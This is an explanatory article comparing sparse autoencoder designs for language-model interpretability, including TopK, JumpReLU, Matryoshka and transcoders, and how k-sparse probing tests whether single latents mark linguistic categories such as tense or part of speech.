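# Sparse autoencoder designs and dictionary sizes compared on linguistic-category probing and feature absorption

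## Sparse dictionaries and the designs compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few learned parts. Researchers train SAEs on language models in the hope that each part will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text, the name of a city or a verb in the past tense. An SAE has thousands or even millions of these parts, which together are called its dictionary. Since 2023 several groups have published modified designs, most of which aim to rewrite the state more accurately without using more parts in the sum. Whether these designs also produce parts that correspond to grammatical categories has to be tested separately.

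A linguistic category is a property that a linguist would mark on a word in context, such as past tense, plural, noun or person name. Each category sorts words into members and non-members, so the past tense includes "walked" but not "walks".

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's vector for a word to predict whether the word belongs to a category. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on new ones.

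*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study a network's layers one by one. By 2021, when Belinkov reviewed them critically in *Probing Classifiers*, they had become a standard tool for studying what language models represent about language. A successful probe supports a fairly weak claim, because it can predict a property that the trained model never uses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, noting that many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks. A probe also needs someone to name the category beforehand, whereas an SAE is trained without labels, so it is interesting when one of its latents matches a category.

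### What a dictionary holds

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the token's *activation*. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transformer layer as having an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each sublayer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. SAEs can read the residual stream, the output of a single sublayer, or the neurons inside an MLP.

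The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in the space of activations instead of its own coordinate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same hypothesis. If this hypothesis is right, the directions to look for outnumber the coordinates, and only a few of them are in use on any one token.

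An SAE looks for them by approximating the activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

A *latent* is one hidden unit of the SAE, and the vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the *decoder direction* of latent $i$. The nonnegative value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly latent $i$ fires on this token, and most of the $f_i$ are zero. The bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. Ideally, the activation for "walked" would be the offset, plus 2.1 times a direction for the past tense, plus 1.2 times a direction for verbs, and perhaps a small remainder.

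The number $m$ is the *dictionary width*. Bricken's group trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on an MLP with 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The researcher chooses the width, so it is not a count of what the model represents. Shi and colleagues say "latent" rather than "feature" because whether a given hidden unit corresponds to anything in the model has to be tested.

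### The ReLU autoencoder

The original design has two steps. An encoder turns the activation into latent strengths, and a decoder turns those back into an activation:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} .$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent. Multiplying it by the activation and adding the encoder bias gives each latent $i$ a raw score, its *pre-activation* $z_i$. An activation function turns these raw scores into outputs. ReLU is an activation function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder directions. Some versions subtract $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation before encoding it, which does not affect the argument.

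Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent strengths, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. Increasing $\lambda$ reduces the number of active latents but makes the reconstruction worse.

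An SAE could halve every latent strength and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty in this loss without changing the output. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the decoder directions at length one.

### L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered

*L0* is the average number of latents that fire on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. L0 is hard to penalise directly in gradient-based training because a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so researchers use the L1 penalty as a substitute.

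Fidelity has two common measures. One is the reconstruction error itself, often as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. This treats every part of the activation alike, whether or not the model relies on it. The other measure, *loss recovered*, asks how well the model still works when it has to run on the reconstruction. A language model's cross-entropy loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a public suite of eight SAE evaluations, define

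$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^{*}$ the loss after the reconstruction has taken the place of the activation, and $H_0$ the loss after a vector of zeros has taken its place. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0.

Loss recovered makes a reconstruction look better than it is, because the baseline $H_0$ is the loss after the residual stream is replaced with zeros, which does enormous damage. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 on the reconstruction and to 13.0 on zeros. Loss recovered is then $(3.2 - 13.0)/(3.0 - 13.0) = 0.98$. If zeros had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 0.90. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss by this formula, yet the model running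 on its reconstructions predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Increasing a dictionary's sparsity lowers its fidelity, so a single dictionary is weak evidence about a design. Researchers train several at different sparsity levels and plot fidelity against L0. The best fidelity a design reaches at each L0 is its *sparsity–reconstruction frontier*, and most of the modifications below began as attempts to improve it.

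### Shrinkage, and two ways around it

The L1 penalty penalises how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so it causes an error called shrinkage, in which latents fire on the right tokens but too weakly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an SAE that has one latent, whose direction is exactly right, and an activation that contains that direction with strength 1. Training minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent's activation is 1/2, not the correct value of 1. This shrinkage does not make the dictionary any sparser, because the latent still fires.

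Their remedy, the *gated* SAE, splits the encoder's work in two. One path decides whether a latent fires, the other how strongly:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big),$$

with $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}$. The bracket equals 1 for a latent whose gate score is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The sparsity penalty now applies to the gate alone, which leaves the other path free to report the full strength.

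The gate is a step function, flat everywhere except at the jump, so no gradient passes back through it. The loss therefore applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate scores and adds a third term, which measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the activation from those same scores. Only this term pushes the gate towards latents that are useful for reconstruction. The extra decoding step increases the compute for each training update by about 50%.

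The gated encoder's two paths share their encoder directions to save parameters, and differ only in scale and bias. This makes the encoder equivalent to a single linear map followed by a threshold, a form called JumpReLU that appears again later.

The gated paper argues that multiplying the shrunken strengths by a constant after training would not work as well as the gated design, because a dictionary trained under the L1 penalty may also have learned worse directions. Shi and colleagues report that, in an ablation in that paper, better directions accounted for most of the gain in fidelity and the removal of shrinkage for only a small part.

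*P-annealing* changes the penalty without changing the encoder. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) proposed it in work on models trained on chess and Othello transcripts. The penalty becomes $\lambda \sum_i f_i^{\,p}$, and the exponent $p$ falls during training from 1, which gives the L1 penalty, to 0.2. As $p$ approaches 0, the sum approaches the number of active latents.

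Under L1, one latent at strength 1 and four latents at strength 0.25 incur the same penalty of 1. At $p = 0.2$, the penalty for the single latent is still 1, while the penalty for the four is $4 \times 0.25^{0.2}$, or about 3.03. Karvonen's team lowers $p$ during training because they saw runs that started with a low exponent get stuck in poor solutions. They also rescale $\lambda$ as $p$ falls to keep the overall strength of the penalty steady.

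### TopK and JumpReLU: new rules for which latents fire

*TopK*, which Gao and colleagues adapted from older work on k-sparse autoencoders, does away with the sparsity penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 .$$

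Removing the L1 term removes the shrinkage it causes. The researcher can also set L0 directly by choosing $k$, whereas a ReLU dictionary needs several training runs with different values of $\lambda$ to get close to a desired sparsity.

The same paper addresses dead latents, a problem that grows with dictionary width. Some latents stop firing during training, and a latent that never fires gets little or no chance to improve. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired over 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they found up to 90% of latents dead. They initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains the strongest dead latents (commonly 512) to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. These changes reduced the dead share to 7% in the 16-million-latent dictionary. The term "TopK SAE" therefore usually refers to the selection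 rule together with this auxiliary loss. Dead latents also affect comparisons of width, because a dictionary with 65,000 latents, half of them dead, has no more working latents than a fully live dictionary half that size.

*JumpReLU* gives every latent its own threshold $\theta_i$ and learns it:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

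A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain that a latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive on tokens where its property is absent. ReLU lets these false positives through, and the threshold is meant to block them. Lowering the bias in a ReLU encoder can also suppress them, but that lowers every genuine activation too, so the magnitudes come out too small again.

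The loss swaps the L1 penalty for L0 itself, $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. This runs into the problem that made people choose L1 in the first place: nudging a threshold usually changes nothing on a given token, so the gradient is zero. The way out is to look at the average over many tokens, which does change smoothly. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i(\mathbf{x}) \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

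Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and $I_i$ measures how much reconstruction would suffer if the latent stopped firing in those borderline cases. It equals twice the threshold times the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Training lowers the threshold when this harm exceeds $\lambda$, so that the latent fires more often, and raises it when the harm is below $\lambda$. In practice the method estimates this harm with a straight-through estimator, using the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. The width of the window has to be tuned, because the estimates are noisy if it is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

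To compare the three rules, suppose a dictionary has five latents with known meanings, and the encoder produces these pre-activations for the token "walked".

| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU threshold | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| past tense | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| plural | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| person name | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| verb | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
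| forms of "walk" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

ReLU keeps four latents, including the plural latent, which is weakly and wrongly active. Lowering all five encoder biases by 0.5 would remove that one, but it would also reduce the past-tense latent to 1.6 and the verb latent to 0.7. TopK keeps two latents and drops the one for forms of "walk", which was correctly active, because two others scored higher. JumpReLU keeps three here, but this depends entirely on the thresholds in the fifth column. If training had set the verb latent's threshold to 1.5, "walked" would not have activated it, and a verb test that used only this latent would have counted a miss.

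TopK ranks a token's latents against each other, so whether the verb latent fires depends on the values of the other latents for that token. JumpReLU compares each latent with its own fixed threshold.

### BatchTopK

Suppose the token before "walked" is "Anna", with pre-activations of 1.8 for the person-name latent, 0.2 for forms of "walk", 0.1 for the plural, and negative values for the other two. TopK with $k = 2$ must keep two latents here as well, so the "walk" latent fires at 0.2 alongside the name latent, even though "Anna" is not a form of "walk". Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, object that a fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of latents, although some tokens carry more information than others.

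*BatchTopK* pools the pre-activations of a whole batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. For our two tokens, it keeps the four largest, 2.1, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9, which leaves three latents for "walked" and one for "Anna". The average is still two per token, so $k$ still controls L0 directly. In a trained dictionary, Bussmann's team found activations on which only one latent fired and others on which more than 80 did. The low counts came mostly from the start-of-text marker, where the model has nothing to represent yet.

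A token's latents now depend on which other tokens share its batch. This is tolerable in training but not in analysis, where the same word in the same sentence should always give the same result. After training, a single fixed threshold therefore replaces the pooling. The BatchTopK paper sets this threshold by averaging the smallest selected value from each of a number of batches. In use, a BatchTopK dictionary is thus a JumpReLU dictionary whose latents all share one threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its dictionaries, with the same switch to a threshold after training.

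### Matryoshka: a loss with several parts

The changes so far concern how many latents fire and how strongly, but not how general the latents are. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) argue that sparsity by itself works against general categories. A wide dictionary can use fewer active latents if a specific latent, say one for commas, also carries the content of "punctuation mark". The general punctuation latent then doesn't fire on commas. This is feature absorption, and the *Matryoshka* SAE is an attempt to prevent it.

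The design puts the latents in a fixed order and picks a series of lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary, like dolls that fit inside one another. The loss adds up the errors of all these attempts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big( \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big) \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} ,$$

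where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss for dead latents from TopK and $\alpha$ its weight.

In a toy dictionary of eight latents, with reconstructions from the first 2, 4 and 8, latent 1 contributes to all three reconstructions and latent 7 only to the last. If latent 1 represents punctuation and latent 7 represents commas, an ordinary SAE can reconstruct commas equally well when latent 1 does not fire on them, provided that latent 7 supplies the missing content. The Matryoshka loss penalizes this arrangement because the two smaller reconstructions exclude latent 7 and would lack the punctuation direction on every comma. Earlier latents therefore tend to represent broad properties that help on many tokens, and later ones represent refinements.

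The researcher chooses how many nested lengths to use and where to put them. The Matryoshka paper tries both fixed lengths and lengths drawn at random for each batch. Shi and colleagues describe the nesting as a hierarchy that the researcher imposes, a caution that applies to linguistic uses. When few latents are available, the loss favours whichever features lower the error most, and these may be broad features of the text's topic or format rather than "noun" or "plural".

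The encoder is ordinary, and the nesting enters only through the loss. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the paper uses BatchTopK to select the active latents. After training, all $m$ latents work together as in any other dictionary. The nesting modestly increases training time and makes reconstruction slightly worse.

### Transcoders: a different target

Every design up to this point reconstructs the vector it receives. A *transcoder* receives the input of a model component, nearly always an MLP, and predicts the component's output. Dunefsky and colleagues write it as

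$$\text{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

and train it to minimise $\|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2$ plus an L1 penalty on the latents. The formula for $\text{TC}$ is the ReLU autoencoder's, symbol for symbol. Only the training target has changed.

Transcoders were designed to trace how a model computes something. An SAE latent before an MLP affects an SAE latent after it through hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the effect varies with the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so that the direct effect of one latent on a latent in a later layer is the product of two factors: how strongly the earlier latent fires on the input, and the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder row. The dot product depends only on the weights, so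 it is the same for every input.

Researchers can also get some idea of what a latent responds to from the weights alone, without any text. Dunefsky's group took one latent from the first MLP of GPT-2 small and multiplied its encoder row by the model's vector for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent apparently responds to Polish and other Eastern European surnames. This is close to a narrow linguistic category, but the researchers chose this latent to illustrate a method, so we can't tell from it how common such latents are.

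A transcoder's different target changes how its scores should be read. In an SAE, a latent's encoder row and decoder direction both lie in the space of the same activation. In a transcoder, the encoder row lies in the MLP's input space and the decoder direction in its output space, so the latent detects one thing and writes another. For instance, a latent that fires on past-tense verbs might write whatever the model needs to predict the next word. The latents also need not retain information that the MLP ignores. Fidelity has to be read separately too, because the transcoder test replaces one MLP and measures how much the model's loss rises, while the test for a residual-stream SAE replaces everything the model has computed so far for that token.

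Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a shortcut to the design and call the result a *skip transcoder*:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_2\,\text{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2 .$$

The first part is a transcoder with TopK in place of ReLU. The term $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\mathbf{x}$ is a linear map from input to output that bypasses the latents. Within any small region of inputs, a ReLU MLP acts as a linear map, often one that mixes many directions at once. A transcoder with 32 active latents can move its output along only 32 directions while the same latents stay on. To address this, the skip term models the linear part of the MLP's behaviour and leaves the rest to the latents. Training starts with $\mathbf{W}_2$ and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and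 $\mathbf{b}_2$ at the average MLP output.

The skip term affects category tests. L0 counts only latents, so it leaves out the part of the output that the skip term supplies. If the MLP only passes a category along linearly, the skip term can carry that category, and no latent has to represent it.

### What "architecture" covers

Papers in this field use "architectures" to cover several kinds of change. SAEBench sorts the modifications into network structure, activation function and loss. Under that scheme, the gated SAE changes the structure; TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU change the activation function; and P-annealing and Matryoshka change the loss. The transcoder fits none of these categories, since Paulo and colleagues say it changes only the objective. They expect it to suffer from feature absorption as much as an SAE does.

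| Design | What changes | Fault it was meant to mend | How one sets L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | the starting point | neurons that respond to unrelated things | tuning λ |
| Gated | encoder structure | shrinkage | tuning λ |
| P-annealing | loss | L1 as a poor stand-in for L0 | tuning λ |
| TopK | activation function | shrinkage; indirect control of sparsity | directly |
| BatchTopK | activation function | same allowance for every token | directly, as an average |
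| JumpReLU | activation function and penalty | weak false positives | tuning λ |
| Matryoshka | loss | feature absorption | directly, with BatchTopK |
| Transcoder | training target | MLPs that are hard to trace through | tuning λ, or directly with TopK |
| Skip transcoder | target, plus a linear bypass | too few directions in the output | directly, with TopK |

Different kinds of design change can be combined. Matryoshka dictionaries usually use BatchTopK, skip transcoders use TopK, and Karvonen's group paired P-annealing with a gated encoder. A nested transcoder would also be possible. A difference between two named designs can therefore have more than one cause. The Matryoshka dictionaries in SAEBench use BatchTopK, so comparing them with plain BatchTopK isolates the nested loss fairly well. Comparing JumpReLU with ReLU mixes the effect of the threshold with that of the penalty, which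 changes from L1 to L0. TopK differs from ReLU in its selection rule, its lack of a penalty, and its auxiliary loss for dead latents.

SAEBench compares the first seven designs in the table while holding much else constant. All were trained on residual-stream activations from one middle layer of each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Widths are roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The target L0 values for each combination were 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The TopK family meets these targets by construction, but designs that rely on a penalty only come near them. A ReLU dictionary and a TopK dictionary with the same target may therefore differ in actual sparsity, and many of the suite's scores vary with sparsity. For this reason, SAEBench recommends training several dictionaries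 per design, with L0 between 20 and 200, and comparing whole curves instead of single points.

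## Testing whether one latent marks a category

The latents in a trained dictionary are unlabelled, so testing whether one of them marks the past tense requires text with the past-tense words labelled and a way to find the latent that best matches those labels. The ideal result is a *clean single latent*, which fires on nearly all instances of a category and on little else. The usual search method is *k-sparse probing*, which trains a linear probe on only the $k$ latents most associated with the category.

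Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, developed the method for a language model's MLP neurons. They ran it on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues adapted it to SAE latents, and it later became one of SAEBench's eight evaluations.

### The procedure

Suppose the category is "text in French". Karvonen and colleagues would test a dictionary for it as follows.

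1. They take 4,000 labelled texts for training and 1,000 for testing, some in French and some in other languages, and cut each to 128 tokens.
2. They run the language model on each text and encode the activation at every token with the SAE. This gives a list of latent strengths for each token.
3. They average each latent's strength over the tokens of a text, leaving out padding and the markers for the start and end. Each text is now one list of averages, with one number per latent.
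4. They rank the latents by how far these averages differ between the French and the other training texts.
5. They fit a logistic regression to the top $k$ latents. It gives each latent a weight, adds a constant and turns the sum into a probability that the text is French.
6. They classify the test texts with it and report its accuracy, the share it gets right.

The ranking score for latent $i$ in step 4 is

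$$s_i = \big|\,\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\,\big| ,$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ is the latent's mean over the members of the category and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ its mean over the non-members. This is a crude measure. A latent with strength 10 on 30% of the French texts has a mean of 3, so it outranks a latent with strength 2 on all of them, although the second is the better detector of French. Karvonen's team chose the measure because it is fast and because Gurnee's group had found that it works about as well as more elaborate ways of selecting units.

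With $k = 1$, the logistic regression is a cut-off on the strength of one latent. Training sets the cut-off and determines which side of it counts as the category, so the score can be high even if the latent fires on non-members. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best single latent for telling whether a historical figure was male fires on references to women. Similarly, a latent that fired on everything except nouns would pass a noun test without being a noun latent.

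Gao and colleagues' version has no ranking step. They fit a separate one-latent logistic regression for every latent in the dictionary and keep the best result:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big] .$$

The label $y$ is 1 for members and 0 for non-members, $\sigma$ converts a sum into a probability, and lower values are better. The term $z_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, its value before TopK selects which latents fire. A latent that rarely fires on a category can therefore still do well on this test if its pre-activations are higher for members than for non-members. So the test can detect a suitable encoder direction in the dictionary, but it doesn't establish that the latent fires on the category.

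### One latent or five

SAEBench runs the test with $k$ set to 1, 2 and 5, and its main comparisons use $k = 1$. The choice of $k$ can change the result. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for the past tense in general but has five narrower ones: one for "was" and "were", one each for "had", "said" and "did", and one for verbs ending in "-ed". A probe on all five would recognise most past-tense verbs, but a probe on only the best of them, the "-ed" latent, would miss every irregular verb. A high score at $k = 5$ with a lower score at $k = 1$ would therefore show that a handful of latents together hold information that no single latent does.

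Gurnee and colleagues point out that a gap between the two scores can have several causes. A model might represent "athlete" as a union of units for particular sports, only one of which is active for any given person. Or it might represent "living female footballer" with three units that are active together, one each for being alive, being female and playing football. In both cases, one unit classifies badly but several together classify well. The second case isn't a fault in the dictionary, because a combination of three properties doesn't need its own latent.

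### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor guide when a category is rare. Take 1,000 tokens, 100 of them past-tense verbs, and an invented latent that fires on 90 of those and on 10 of the other 900. It gives 90 true positives (TP), 10 false positives (FP) and 10 false negatives (FN), and it is correctly silent on the remaining 890 tokens. Its accuracy is 980/1,000, or 0.98. Three other measures leave out the correct silences:

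$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on past-tense verbs. Recall is the share of past-tense verbs on which it fires. F1 combines them and is low if either is low. All three are 0.90 for this latent. The table compares it with three others on the same tokens.

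| Invented latent | Fires on past tense | Fires on other tokens | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| past tense | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| the word "said" | 20 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| all verbs | 100 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| never fires | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.90 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

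The "said" latent does not fire on four out of five past-tense verbs, but its accuracy is only six points below that of the real past-tense latent. A latent that never fires also has an accuracy of 0.90.

A more even mix of members and non-members makes low recall easier to spot. SAEBench draws its tasks so that members make up at least 20%. With equal numbers of each, the "said" latent's accuracy would fall to 0.60. But an even mix favours latents that are too general. The verb latent fires on all past-tense verbs and about 7% of other tokens, so its accuracy on an even mix is 0.97. The real past-tense latent would score lower, at 0.94.

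The remedy is to choose harder non-members. Gurnee's group did this for tense by using only other verbs as non-members. On an even mix of past-tense and other verbs, the general verb latent would fire on every word and be right only half the time. The same paper uses politicians to show why choosing non-members is difficult. A probe can't separate "politician" from "person" if the non-members are random words, because few of those refer to people, but it can't separate "politician" from "anything political" if they are all names of other people.

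Even a high F1 depends on which examples are in the test, because the test can count false positives only among those examples. One of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. When they counted its activations over all the text, less than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section headings. The random negative examples had contained too few headings to lower the F1 much. The problem was more extreme for two-word phrases such as "social security". Many single neurons separated one phrase almost perfectly from phrases that shared one of its words, but on a wider body of text the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. SAE latents are supposed to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons like these, but tests of latents have the same limitation.

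Precision and recall also help show what a unit responds to. In Pythia 6.9B, the largest model Gurnee and colleagues studied, a search for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fired on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. A search for verbs in general found a neuron with high precision and low recall, which fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. Neither neuron matched a standard grammatical category, and accuracy alone would not have shown which words each one fired on.

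### What the tests contain

SAEBench draws its 35 binary probing tasks from five datasets. They cover the profession of the person in a short biography, the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of code files, and the topic of news articles. None of them concerns tense, number, part of speech or named entities. A separate SAEBench test works on individual tokens, but it categorizes them by first letter.

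Larger collections don't fill the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 binary datasets, and *sae-probes*, a k-sparse probing test added to SAEBench after publication, also has 113, evidently the same ones. Thirty of them involve named people, places or works, with tasks such as deciding whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a place is in Italy or whether a title belongs to a song. In all of these, the text contains a name and the probe has to recover a fact about the person, place or work it names. No dataset in the collection tests finding names in running text or telling person names from place names. Several others test common sense about time, such as the order or typical frequency of events, but not verb tense.

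Gao and colleagues' list of 61 tasks, which overlaps heavily with this one, includes eight attributes of people, nine languages, 21 two-word phrases, and questions about science, ethics and everyday reasoning. The two tasks closest to grammar are CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and WiC, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The exception is the oldest collection, which Gurnee's group built from a treebank, a body of text annotated for grammar. Its tasks cover 16 parts of speech, 29 grammatical relations such as subject and object, and 22 other properties, including past tense and plural. It also lacks a task on kinds of named entity, though proper noun is one of the parts of speech.

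| Collection | Units tested | Tasks | Tense | Number | Part of speech | Finding named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | SAE latents | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | SAE latents | 113 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues | SAE latents | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | MLP neurons | 157 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

SAEBench uses the probing method from Gurnee's paper but not its grammatical tasks, so a design's score on any of the first three collections is at most indirect evidence about linguistic categories.

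CoLA comes closest to an exception, and it shows how much a score can depend on the labels. In a dictionary with a million latents, Kantamneni's team found one that appears to fire on ungrammatical text. It matched the official labels only moderately well, but many of the sentences where they disagreed looked plainly ungrammatical. The team therefore had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote. By that standard, a quarter of the CoLA labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was right more often than either an ordinary probe or a probe on 128 latents, both trained on the faulty labels.

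### Document averages and token categories

SAEBench's averaging step suits its own tasks, such as identifying a text's language, because they concern the text as a whole. It works poorly for grammatical categories because almost any 128-token English passage contains nouns, verbs and plurals. There is therefore no natural set of "plural" passages to compare with the rest.

Averaging also discards where the latent fired, which a token-level test needs to know. Suppose one latent fires with strength 2 on every token of a French text, and another fires with strength 8 only on French nouns, which make up a quarter of the tokens. Both average 2, so the test cannot distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues note this limit in their own language probes, which also used averages. To check that their French neuron responded to French in general, they then had to record its activation on every token.

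A grammatical latent can also be mistaken for a topic latent. News reports use the past tense more than product descriptions do, so a past-tense latent would probably have a higher average activation on news and could score well on a topic task. The score would then count as evidence that the dictionary represents topics, and nothing in it would show that it came from a grammatical latent.

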